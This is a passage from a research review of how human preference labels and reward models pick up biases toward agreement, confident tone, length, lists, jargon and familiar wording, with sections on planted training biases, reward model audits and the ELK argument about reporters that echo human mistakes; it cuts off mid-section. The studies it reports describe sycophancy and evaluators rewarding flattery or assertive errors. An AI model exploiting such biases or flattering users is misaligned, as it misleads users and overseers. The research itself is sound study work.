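| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore harmless, because it appears where the user is right. Chatbot Arena is the worrying exception, because its largest gap in the table is on invalid moral and interpersonal claims. Its voters judge replies to their own opinions, which may make validation more attractive. However, the gap is a raw comparison, and the two answers in an Arena pair usually come from different models, so the more agreeable answer may have won for another reason.

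Similar answers only partly explain the small gap in Community Alignment. The two answers tied on agreeableness in 70% of its pairs, compared with 40% in HH-RLHF and 52% in Chatbot Arena. Among the remaining pairs, people chose the more agreeable answer 52% of the time in Community Alignment and 59% in each of the other two. Raters seem to differ in how much they reward agreeableness when they have different instructions and see different answers.

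Sharma and colleagues also tested crowdworkers on 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five people without internet access read a message from a user who believed it, then chose between a reply that corrected it with an explanation and a reply that agreed with it persuasively. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The raters were not the users who held the misconceptions, so the experiment mainly tests whether people can spot a persuasive falsehood. Their mistakes are closer to judgment errors than to a bias towards agreement.

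### Confident tone and factual errors

People also have trouble noticing errors in confident writing. Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them written by language models, from 1 to 5. Another group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, much more than factual errors or errors that misrepresented the request. Crowdworkers also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals, probably because checking a fact takes more effort than spotting a refusal.

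In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the model's answers with instructions that the crowdworkers could not see. Some instructions asked for answers written "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and others for cautious, uncertain ones. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers annotated 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. The crowdworkers tended to miss factual errors, more often in assertive answers and less often in cautious ones. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers.

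This is stronger evidence than a correlation, though the instructions changed more than the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The model also refused 24% of requests under the cautious instruction, up from 3.5%. Hosking and colleagues left the refusals out of the main analysis, and the comparison with their own annotations accounts for the change in true errors. But they knew what they were looking for, which may have influenced their annotations.

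The experiment measured how people mark errors, and the link to preferences is less certain. Assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, but good answers may sound assertive because they are good. In HH-RLHF, Movva and colleagues found that an answer's win rate was 14 points lower when it expressed uncertainty or deflected the question. Raters may be right to want an answer where one is possible, but an evaluator trained on their choices could still learn to penalise uncertainty when the facts are uncertain.

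### Familiar wording

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour text that sounds familiar, a tendency they call typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to regard text that is easy to process as truer and better. To look for this in preference data, the researchers split the reward that an answer receives into three parts:

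r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r_true is the answer's real usefulness and ε is noise. The middle term represents familiarity, using π_ref(y | x), the probability a base model gives the answer. If α is above zero, more familiar wording raises the reward even when the answer is no more useful.

They estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated individual answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, they checked whether the more predictable answer got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and both results are very unlikely to be due to chance. An answer's chance of getting the higher rating was roughly 41% when it was one standard deviation less predictable than its rival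 and 59% when it was one standard deviation more predictable, a difference of 17 to 19 percentage points.

The HelpSteer result shows that familiarity predicts ratings even after accounting for correctness, but not that familiarity causes them. Of two equally correct answers, the more predictable one may also be clearer, better organised or closer to the question, and raters should reward that. A controlled test would ask people to choose between familiar and unusual wordings of the same content.

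*Verbalized Sampling* also reports that, on two datasets with human labels, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 52% to 61% of pairs. The figures were similar on two other datasets, but GPT-4 labelled one of them and the other has a mixture of labels, so those results are weaker evidence about human preferences.

If the bias is real, it matters most for requests with many equally good answers, such as a joke about coffee. Developers usually train a policy to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference model, and a number β sets the penalty for moving. In theory, when the true usefulness of several answers is equal and the reference is the base model, the trained policy gives each a probability proportional to

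π_ref(y | x)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

With γ = 2, a joke that was three times as likely as another under the base model becomes nine times as likely. The published estimates of α can't be used directly in this formula, because they are based on the average log-probability per piece of text, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The direction of the effect would be the same.

### Features found without a list

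The studies of agreement, tone and wording all began with a feature that researchers already suspected. Movva and colleagues instead searched for features automatically in seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that summarises its meaning, and subtracted one list from the other for each pair of answers. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each difference with a few recurring features. It learned 32 features per dataset, of which about four were active in a typical pair.

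GPT-5 wrote a short description of each feature from five examples, and a second model checked the description against new pairs. The researchers used the human choices only after finding the features, to estimate how each one changed the win rate at equal length. On average, predicting the choices from the features improved on guessing by 67% as much as a fine-tuned reward model did.

The datasets often contradict each other. Flippant jokes helped answers win on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt them in HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF raters marked answers down by 14 points for going along with violent or illegal requests. On Chatbot Arena, the strongest preference was against refusals, which lowered the win rate by 31 points. The examples with the most pronounced refusals were ones where the model correctly refused a toxic request.

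Arena voters who dislike refusals may be expressing exactly what they want. If so, their labels are accurate, though a developer can still decide not to train on them. Other preferences are matters of taste, and averaging hides the differences between people. Community Alignment raters strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. An evaluator that always rewards lists would be wrong for those people, even though it learned from accurate labels.

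A test by Prolific, a company that collects data from online participants, shows that explanations of human choices can mislead. Prolific had a language model explain choices it was shown, turned the explanations into features, and scored the features again without revealing the choices. Using these features made predictions 1.4 points worse, and the company concluded that the explanations were rationalisations. Movva and colleagues' method is less prone to this problem because it finds features before it uses the choices. Their features can still be stand-ins for something else, but a model can learn a feature from the labels even if that feature didn't cause people's choices.

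### The rater's state of mind

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that the same person may judge differently under strain. Some people who compare answers may also label violent or abusive material for the same contractors, and distress from that work could affect their comparisons. The paper gives a plan for testing this hypothesis but reports no measurements of the effect. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less about people who rank answers.

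Their argument about what would follow is mathematical. If a rater in state s gives answer y a score of r(y | s), the labels reflect an average over all the states in which people worked:

P(y beats y′) = average over s of σ(r(y | s) − r(y′ | s))

Here σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose rested raters choose a soothing answer over a blunt one 50% of the time, strained raters choose it 70% of the time, and each group supplies half the labels. The dataset will show a 60% preference for the soothing answer, and collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove this bias. If rest and strain shifted judgments by equal amounts in opposite directions, the effects would mostly cancel out.

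If working conditions change how raters judge, the usual quality checks might miss it, because raters under the same conditions could all change in the same way and still agree with one another. To detect the change, a company would need to compare the same people's choices at different points in a shift, or before and after distressing work. Outsiders rarely have the records to do this.

### Labels without a stable preference

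Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether many labels record a preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that their answers to the same question months later can look almost random. People also form opinions on the spot from whatever the question's wording brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the same happens when raters judge whether an answer is harmful, neutral or appropriate.

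Preference labels partly record raters' inconsistency. PRISM raters scored answers on a 100-point scale, and some scored the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One rater scored a model's greeting in reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

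The reason for the inconsistency is more debatable. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 cases, formed one on the spot in 14, made a mistake such as careless reading in four, and had a genuine but unsettled view in one. These proportions apply only to scores already known to be inconsistent, not to labels in general. The classification also depended on whether the content gave people any basis for a preference, so the greeting could hardly have been placed in another group.

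Scores on a scale may also be less stable than choices between two answers. Someone who can't decide whether a greeting deserves 50 or 100 may still reliably prefer it to a rude reply. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between concrete answers can be easier, and that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They also accept that a person who picks the same answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning from.

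Defenders of current practice reply that inconsistent labels average out in a large dataset, but this works only if people without a preference choose at random rather than fall back on a visible cue. Suppose 40% of raters have no view about a pair and 70% of those pick the longer answer, while the other raters split evenly. The longer answer then wins 58% of the time, and an evaluator trained on these labels learns to reward length because of raters who had no opinion.

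Ghafouri and colleagues found some evidence that inconsistent raters tend to give lower harm ratings. PluriHarms raters with above-average inconsistency rated harm about 13 points lower than the others, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of this pattern may have a simpler explanation, since two ratings can't differ much when a rater scores almost everything close to 100.

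Nobody knows how common the problem is in ordinary preference pairs, because few datasets include repeat judgments of the same pair by the same person. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) provide indirect evidence in *When Data is the Algorithm*. They scored five open datasets with a separate reward model, and in four of them the chosen answer got the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Some of the labels that don't match the scores may be arbitrary choices between nearly identical answers. But GPT-4 supplied the labels for part of this data, and the reward model's scores may be wrong instead, since it was also trained on preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating a small share of the items, which would show how many labels are stable and whether the unstable ones tend to favour features such as length.

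## How training turns a small imbalance into a strong preference

A reward model can predict people's labels accurately and still have a much stronger preference than those people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a dataset Skywork published for training reward models. When only one answer was structured as a list, that answer was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time.

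Suppose a reward model has nothing else to go on. Its Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the structured answer leads by

ln(0.655 / 0.345) ≈ 0.64

This is exactly right as a prediction of the labels. But a developer who uses the scores to rank answers looks only at which score is higher, so the structured answer always comes first when two answers are otherwise equal. A 51% majority in the labels would produce the same ranking, with a lead of only 0.04.

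The size of the lead matters when the content differs too. Suppose 60% of labellers would choose the plain answer if both answers had the same formatting. Its content advantage is then worth 0.41 points, less than the 0.64 points for structure, so the reward model ranks the plain answer second. The same formula implies that 56% of labellers would choose the structured answer, so the ranking matches majority preference. But the ranking doesn't show that 44% would choose the plain answer, or that most labellers thought the plain answer had better content.

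This calculation attributes the whole imbalance to structure, which may be a mistake. Suppose labellers ignore formatting and always choose the more complete answer, and the structured answer happens to be more complete in 65.5% of pairs. A reward model that always detected completeness would give structure no points, but one that never did would still give it 0.64 points, a preference that no labeller had. Real reward models detect good content some of the time, so they are likely to give visible features part of the credit for it.

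### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues built counterfactual pairs for five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrote the exaggerated version to tone the feature back down. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other and not with the original answer, so both contain the unrequested changes that rewriting tends to introduce.

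The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The flattery questions expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The vagueness questions were about research on language processing, where a vague answer is clearly worse. Four reward models trained on the Skywork collection scored the pairs, and three prompted judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) compared them. Three people also voted on each pair.

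The main measure is the skew rate, the share of pairs in which an evaluator picks the exaggerated version. On average, the reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while the human majority chose it in 33.7%. The reward models split almost evenly on jargon, choosing the version with more of it in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in only 20.9%. The reward models chose the vague version in about 61% of pairs, also far more often than people did. They chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people chose it about as often.

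Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness and about 15% for structure. Part of this comes from people disagreeing with each other. When three people choose between two answers, at least two must agree, so the study's agreement measure can't fall below 67%, and random choices would average 75%. Agreement was 86% for vagueness (where the voters were the researchers themselves), 81% for structure and 77% for jargon, but only 74% for flattery and 72% for length. People may well dislike extra length overall, but the majority choice on a single pair was close to arbitrary.

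Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly each feature correlated with the choices on these pairs. The average correlation was −0.12 for people, who tended slightly to avoid the exaggerated version, and +0.36 for a reward model. They conclude that ordinary preference training magnifies subtle artifacts in the data.

Their results support this only in part. For structure, a 65.5% imbalance in the labels went with a skew rate of 89.5%. This looks like the clearest case, but people had the same preference on the controlled pairs. When only one answer in a training pair had jargon, the label favoured that answer 54.4% of the time. If jargon had consistently raised an answer's score, even slightly, the reward models should have chosen the answer with jargon in nearly every controlled pair. They chose it in about half, which is still more than twice the human rate. This is probably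 because jargon accompanies expert content in ordinary answers, and the reward models attributed some of that content's value to the jargon.

The labels in the Skywork collection also do not all come from humans, so some of the imbalance may come from models' choices. The collection combines several datasets, including WildGuard, which is about safety, and OffsetBias, which other researchers built to counter known biases in evaluators.

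On flattery, the reward models, which were fine-tuned on preferences, were closer to human judgment than the prompted judges were. People chose the flattering version in about 50% of pairs, the reward models slightly less often, and the prompted judges in about 75% to 85%. The reward models and prompted judges started from different base models, so the fine-tuning may not be the reason for the difference.

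### Planting a bias on purpose

Researchers can measure how much bias an evaluator learns by adding a known bias to its training data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by GPT-4, and removed every example that contained the format they wanted to test. They then added a small number of pairs in which the chosen answer had the format and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They trained reward models from Llama 3 8B on this mixture and tested each format on 200 new counterfactual pairs. The table shows how often the reward model picked the formatted version.

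| Share of planted pairs | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The dataset had no more than 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% of it is at most about 500 pairs. For lists, about 100 pairs were enough to produce most of the effect.

The planted pairs had an unusually strong effect because they all favoured lists, and the rest of the dataset contained no lists that could have weakened the preference. When the labels always favour a feature, the loss keeps falling as the score gap between responses with and without it widens, so the gap keeps growing until training stops. The experiment therefore shows how little data can create a preference, but natural artifacts are usually weaker and compete with other features.

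In the first row of the table, the reward model slightly favoured bold text, choosing it in 57.5% of 200 pairs, even though its training data contained none. That result is only just distinguishable from chance, but the preference could have come from Llama 3, which already used a lot of bold text in its answers.

Small imbalances in ordinary data don't reliably predict the preferences that result. Zhang and colleagues counted exclamation marks in the training data of a reward model called FsfairX. They appeared in 15.4% of chosen answers and 15.9% of rejected ones, and FsfairX picked the version with exclamation marks in only 28.5% of counterfactual pairs. In the data for Zephyr, a model trained with DPO, exclamation marks were also slightly rarer in chosen answers (22.5% against 24.0%), yet Zephyr's implied scores were higher for the version with exclamation marks in 72% of pairs.

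The type of evaluator affects how much of a planted bias it learns. In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model and a fine-tuned judge, Con-J, from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. To train Con-J, they had the Qwen model write several judgments of each pair of responses, with reasons. They then used DPO to raise the probability of judgments that matched the human label and lower the probability of the others.

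For this test, Ye and colleagues trained evaluators on maths problems, each with a right answer marked as chosen and a wrong one marked as rejected. In some pairs, GPT-4o rewrote the right answer in a conversational style and the wrong one in a formal style. In a separate version of the experiment, GPT-4o lengthened the right answer by restating it at the end. The researchers varied the share of biased pairs, then tested the evaluators on pairs with the bias reversed, where the conversational or longer answer was wrong.

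When every training pair had the planted bias, all the evaluators got more than 99% of the training data right. They could have done this by checking the maths or by recognising the style, and would have scored the same either way. Con-J did better than the reward model on the reversed pairs, where the two methods gave different results. A version of Con-J that gave a verdict without reasons did significantly worse than full Con-J once more than a fifth of the pairs had the style bias, or more than a third had the length bias. On ordinary maths problems, the reasons made little difference. Without any planted bias, Con-J and the reward model scored 85.0% and 84.8% at maths, so Con-J's advantage probably didn't come from greater mathematical skill.

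Ye and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a reward model has a new output layer that starts with random weights, so it depends heavily on the labels, while a judge gives its verdict by predicting text, which it has already learned to do. The second is that writing reasons trains the judge to attend to content. Both are plausible, but the formal argument assumes that pretraining has already brought the model closer to an ideal evaluator. The judge's reasons also don't reliably show how it decides. As training went on, GPT-4o rated Con-J's reasons as more correct but less consistent with its verdicts.

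Fine-tuned judges can still learn a bias almost completely. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied judges that read the log of an AI agent's work and identify the step where it went wrong. They fine-tuned judges on 311 logs from an agent that plays text games, which form one part of a larger benchmark. The benchmark's makers had instructed the agent to make a mistake at one step and then let it continue. By accident, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at that step. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning, regardless of what the reasoning says, finds the mistake in 99.7% of logs.

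Xu and Gao fine-tuned two Qwen models in two runs each. All four resulting judges scored between 99.7% and 100% on logs not used in training, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1 as a prompted judge. Xu and Gao then had another model write plausible reasoning for the steps after the mistake, so that the reasoning no longer stopped there. The scores of the judges with 1.5 billion parameters fell by 98 and 99 percentage points, and those of the judges with 8 billion fell by 36 and 31. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. Before fine-tuning, the larger Qwen model lost only 4.5 points, so the added text was not confusing enough to explain the collapse.

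The larger fine-tuned judges still scored about 64% and 69% on the altered logs, better than GPT-4.1 did on the originals. They may have learned something useful about finding mistakes, or they may have used another shortcut, since a simple word-counting classifier could find every faulty step by its distinctive wording. These labels came from planted errors instead of human preferences, and few preference datasets contain a cue this reliable. The danger for a developer is the same with either kind of label, because a judge that uses a shortcut will also score well on a test set drawn from the same source as its training data.

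### An audit of newer reward models

Developers now try to remove the best-known biases from their training data. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this has worked. It covers four recent reward models, three from Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and an older, smaller one from the OpenAssistant project. Most of its tests judge the models on correctness, using questions with a known answer.

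To test for length bias, they paired wrong answers to maths problems, about 180 words long, with right answers of similar length, and then with right answers that a model had expanded to nearly 480 words. The first two columns of the table show how often each reward model preferred the right answer in these two pairings. The third shows its average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, across four benchmarks when the right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The last shows how often it preferred a wrong answer that the user had suggested, on questions it got right without the suggestion.

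| Reward model | Right answer, normal length | Right answer, expanded | Loss from hedging | Agrees with user's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63% |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 31% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 24% |

The older model has the familiar bias towards long answers. It can't tell right answers from wrong ones when they are equally long, and it scores well on expanded answers only because of this bias. The newer models have the opposite problem and often prefer a short wrong answer to a long right one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers curated to discourage verbosity. The expansion may also have introduced some errors or confusing text, which a reward model would be right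 to penalise.

The newer models do not penalise length everywhere. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, their scores still rose with answer length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. This does not prove a bias towards length, since the longer answers there may be better, but it means that a single correction for length could help with some requests and do harm with others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, 2026) found that a length penalty shortened a policy's answers, as intended, but also made them more overconfident and less accurate.

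The results for hedging illustrate how ranking can turn a moderate preference into a nearly uniform one. Fein and colleagues paired a wrong answer stated directly with the same wrong answer after an expression of doubt. The hedged version is better because it warns the user. On maths problems, the four newer models chose the hedged version in only 0.7% to 5.6% of pairs. In HH-RLHF, human raters had marked down answers that expressed uncertainty by 14 points, a clear preference but far from unanimous. The datasets are different, so the comparison is only suggestive. The effect also depends on the subject. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the Ai2 model chose the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time.

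Agreement with the user is harder to correct than the other biases. Fein and colleagues tried to remove each bias by finding a corresponding direction in the reward model's internal activity and deleting the component along it. This worked fairly well for length and hedging, but it tended to reduce useful agreement as well as harmful agreement. It is useful for a reward model to learn that agreement predicts a good answer, because users are often right.

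Reward models also have a form of position bias. They score one answer at a time, so the order of two competing answers cannot affect them, but the order of options within a question can. When a question listed several possible answers in a sentence, accuracy depended on whether the right one came first or last. The newer models mostly did better when it came first, with gaps of 0 to 24 percentage points. The older model did better when it came last, by up to 37 points.

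The audit also tested whether reward models favor the writing style of particular models. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers by many models and measured how predictable each answer was to ten language models. For each of the ten, they subtracted the answer's typical predictability across the other nine, which left a measure of how much the answer resembled that model's style. They then correlated this measure with the reward models' scores.

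Ignoring sign, the correlations averaged about 0.1 for every reward model, which corresponds to roughly 1% of the variation in how the answers ranked. Some were much larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to answers that were unusually predictable to Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37, and three of the five gave lower scores to answers in the style of the older Llama 2 chat models.

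This does not look like reward models simply favoring the style of related models. Skywork's smallest reward model was built on Qwen3-0.6B, yet its scores had a slightly negative correlation with that model's style, and the OpenAssistant model favored the Qwen2.5 style without being based on Qwen. The five reward models could have learned the same preference from shared training data. But the study did not control for answer quality. If Qwen2.5-7B assigns a higher probability to well-written answers than the other models do, an unbiased reward model would show the same correlation. Fein and colleagues describe the scores as contaminated by style, and their evidence is compatible with that, but it doesn't rule out quality as the cause.

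### Do evaluators learn to copy people's mistakes?

Most of the preferences discussed so far are ones that the labellers did not hold, or held less strongly than the evaluator did. A different worry is that an evaluator might learn the labellers' judgment very well, including its faults. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the best-known version of this argument.

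"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" imagines an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show, and people who watch the video answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The developers use these answers to train a part of the system called the reporter, which should answer the same questions from what the system knows. Training could produce a "direct translator", which puts the system's knowledge into words, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person would believe after watching the video. If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing picture in front of the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

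The two reporters give the same answer to every question that the people answered correctly, so those answers fit both reporters equally well. If the people make a mistake, the human simulator fits the data better, because it reproduces the mistake. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, since the problem exists even without them. The mistakes are central for preference labels, because raters make many.

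Suppose labellers choose the correct answer 80% of the time on nine tenths of the pairs. On the remaining tenth, the wrong answer is written so confidently that 80% of them choose it. An evaluator that never scores a wrong answer above a correct one does best on these misleading pairs by scoring both answers equally, which gives it an average loss of 0.52 across all pairs. An evaluator that scores the wrong answer higher on the misleading pairs can reduce that loss to 0.50. Training therefore favours the evaluator that makes the labellers' mistake. If the mistakes were scattered at random instead, copying them would not reduce the loss on new data, because no evaluator could predict them.

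The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment missed more factual errors when the tone was assertive. A reward model could therefore predict some of their mistakes by giving higher scores for an assertive tone, without a detailed model of human psychology.

Whether training produces this result in practice depends on what the model already knows and how easily it can represent the mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using weak models in place of people. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. If the larger model had only learned to imitate, it would have been no better than its supervisor. On a range of language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 closed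 about half of the performance gap between that supervisor and a GPT-4 model trained on correct labels. The larger models copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, but they agreed with their supervisors less as the difference in ability grew.

This is evidence against the strongest form of the worry, but the students recovered far less of the gap on the task most like training an evaluator, which was predicting preferences between ChatGPT answers. The set-up may also make imitation look less likely than it is. Burns and colleagues point out that a large model may have no convenient way to represent a small model's mistakes, but it has learned a great deal about people from their writing. Human mistakes could therefore be easier for it to copy.

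The accuracy of the labels does not determine how good a student will be, and a student can even do worse than its supervisors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows this for a simple type of student, whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, with mistakes measured by squared error. Such a student inherits the part of its supervisors' error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations. The student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending only on whether the supervisors' largest mistakes are of a kind it can represent.

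Fine-tuned language models are not linear learners, so the result applies to them only by analogy. If the analogy holds, an evaluator should readily inherit a preference for lists or an assured tone, because both are visible in the text. It should mostly filter out the effects of a rater's tiredness, unless those effects are tied to something visible in the answers, such as a cue that tired raters fall back on. Xu and Gao's results are also consistent with the analogy. Their smaller model depended almost entirely on the shortcut, while the larger one kept much of its accuracy without it, though two models are not enough to establish a trend.

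The reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* predicted human preferences poorly. People rejected jargon and extra length in most of the controlled pairs, and a model that predicted people well would have done the same. These raters were not the ones who labelled the training data, but the gap between their choices and the models' is large enough to suggest that the models had learned what tends to accompany a preferred answer instead of what makes people prefer it. More human comparisons, especially between answers that differ in a single feature, could correct a tolerance for jargon that raters do not share, but not a factual mistake that most raters make, because the new labels would contain the same mistake.

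## Values and social groups: what comes from the base model and what from the labels

A reward model is built on a language model that has learned a great deal from other text before preference training begins. Here, "base model" means that starting model, whether raw or already turned into an assistant. A developer might train the reward model on 80,000 preference pairs about recipes, code and homework, then use it to score answers about ambition or family life. Where the pairs give little guidance, the scores depend more on the base model.

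Finished reward models usually differ in both base model and labels, so comparing them can't show which of the two caused a preference. Separating the causes requires training different base models on the same labels, or one base model on different labels, and few researchers have done either.

### "Love" and "Freedom"

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested reward models with questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, some of the same researchers had scored every token (a word or part of a word that the model handles as one unit) in a model's vocabulary as a possible answer. This finds the highest-scoring token without anyone having to guess the candidates. Two reward models from one developer were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma scored variants of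 "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

To see whether this difference was general, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. They used a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into two kinds of value. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. The researchers wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

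When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. A model that gave the word "success" a high score regardless of the question would have ranked it high both times, so the reversal suggests that the scores reflect something about the values. The differences were moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3, compared with five and none for the Gemma-based models.

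A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may have more to do with the words than with the values.

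The split between agency and communion was already present in the base models. Christian and colleagues measured the probabilities that small Gemma and Llama models gave to 82 of the nouns as answers. They found the same pattern in both the pretrained and assistant versions, so post-training can't have created it.

They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. In theory, training a policy against a reward multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The log of the ratio between the new and old probabilities therefore recovers the reward, apart from a scaling factor and a constant for each prompt. To find the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, the researchers scored each token y as

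score(y) = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p and q are the probabilities that Gemma and Llama, respectively, give to the token. The log ratio alone can be very large for tokens that neither model would write, and multiplying by the average probability prevents these from dominating. Of more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score, and only a formatting mark scored lower than "Love". "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 assistant with a Gemma 2 assistant. The gap generally grew with model size, up to 70 billion parameters for Llama and 27 billion for Gemma.

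### Identical labels, different base models

Christian and colleagues then trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings for both. Some runs used about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, and others used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. They saved a copy of the model every 1,000 steps and used it to score the whole vocabulary again.

On the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the first saved copy, narrowed until about a third of the way through training, and then stabilised without closing. Each model had moved towards the other. The Gemma-based model came to rank "choice" higher and "neighbors" and "volunteers" lower, while the Llama-based model came to rank "families" and "marriages" higher and "accuracy" and "decision" lower.

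More labels reduced the difference further, and the researchers needed roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate it. The runs with more pairs also had more training steps, so the experiment doesn't fully separate their effects. The plateau in the Skywork run suggests that extra steps on the same data would not have been enough.

A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B was more resistant to training. It preferred communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and the gap did not narrow during training on the Skywork pairs but, if anything, widened. After 106,000 pairs from the other collection, the Qwen-based model still differed from both of the others. Training on the same labels was therefore not enough to give the three models the same values.

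A large gap also remained between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. This is weaker evidence that labels can't remove the gap, because those developers added a term to the training objective to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and that term may also have preserved the model's values.

The controlled runs used only models with two or three billion parameters, and the researchers trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, which may have limited how far the values could move. They tracked two kinds of value using one-word answers. The earlier work found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers, but nobody has shown how much the difference affects the scores of ordinary paragraphs. Because "love" and "freedom" are both reasonable answers, the bias is easier to see when two evaluators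 are compared. If both learn from the same people's choices and still disagree, at least one of them models those people inaccurately.

### Answers that state a gender or race

Labels had much more influence in an experiment on identity, *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained reward models from seven base models on Reddit questions and comments, using upvotes to decide which comment people preferred. They then added a short statement, such as "I am a woman." or "I am black.", to the start of an answer. Unlike the usual reward models, theirs read both answers together, but they used the same training loss.

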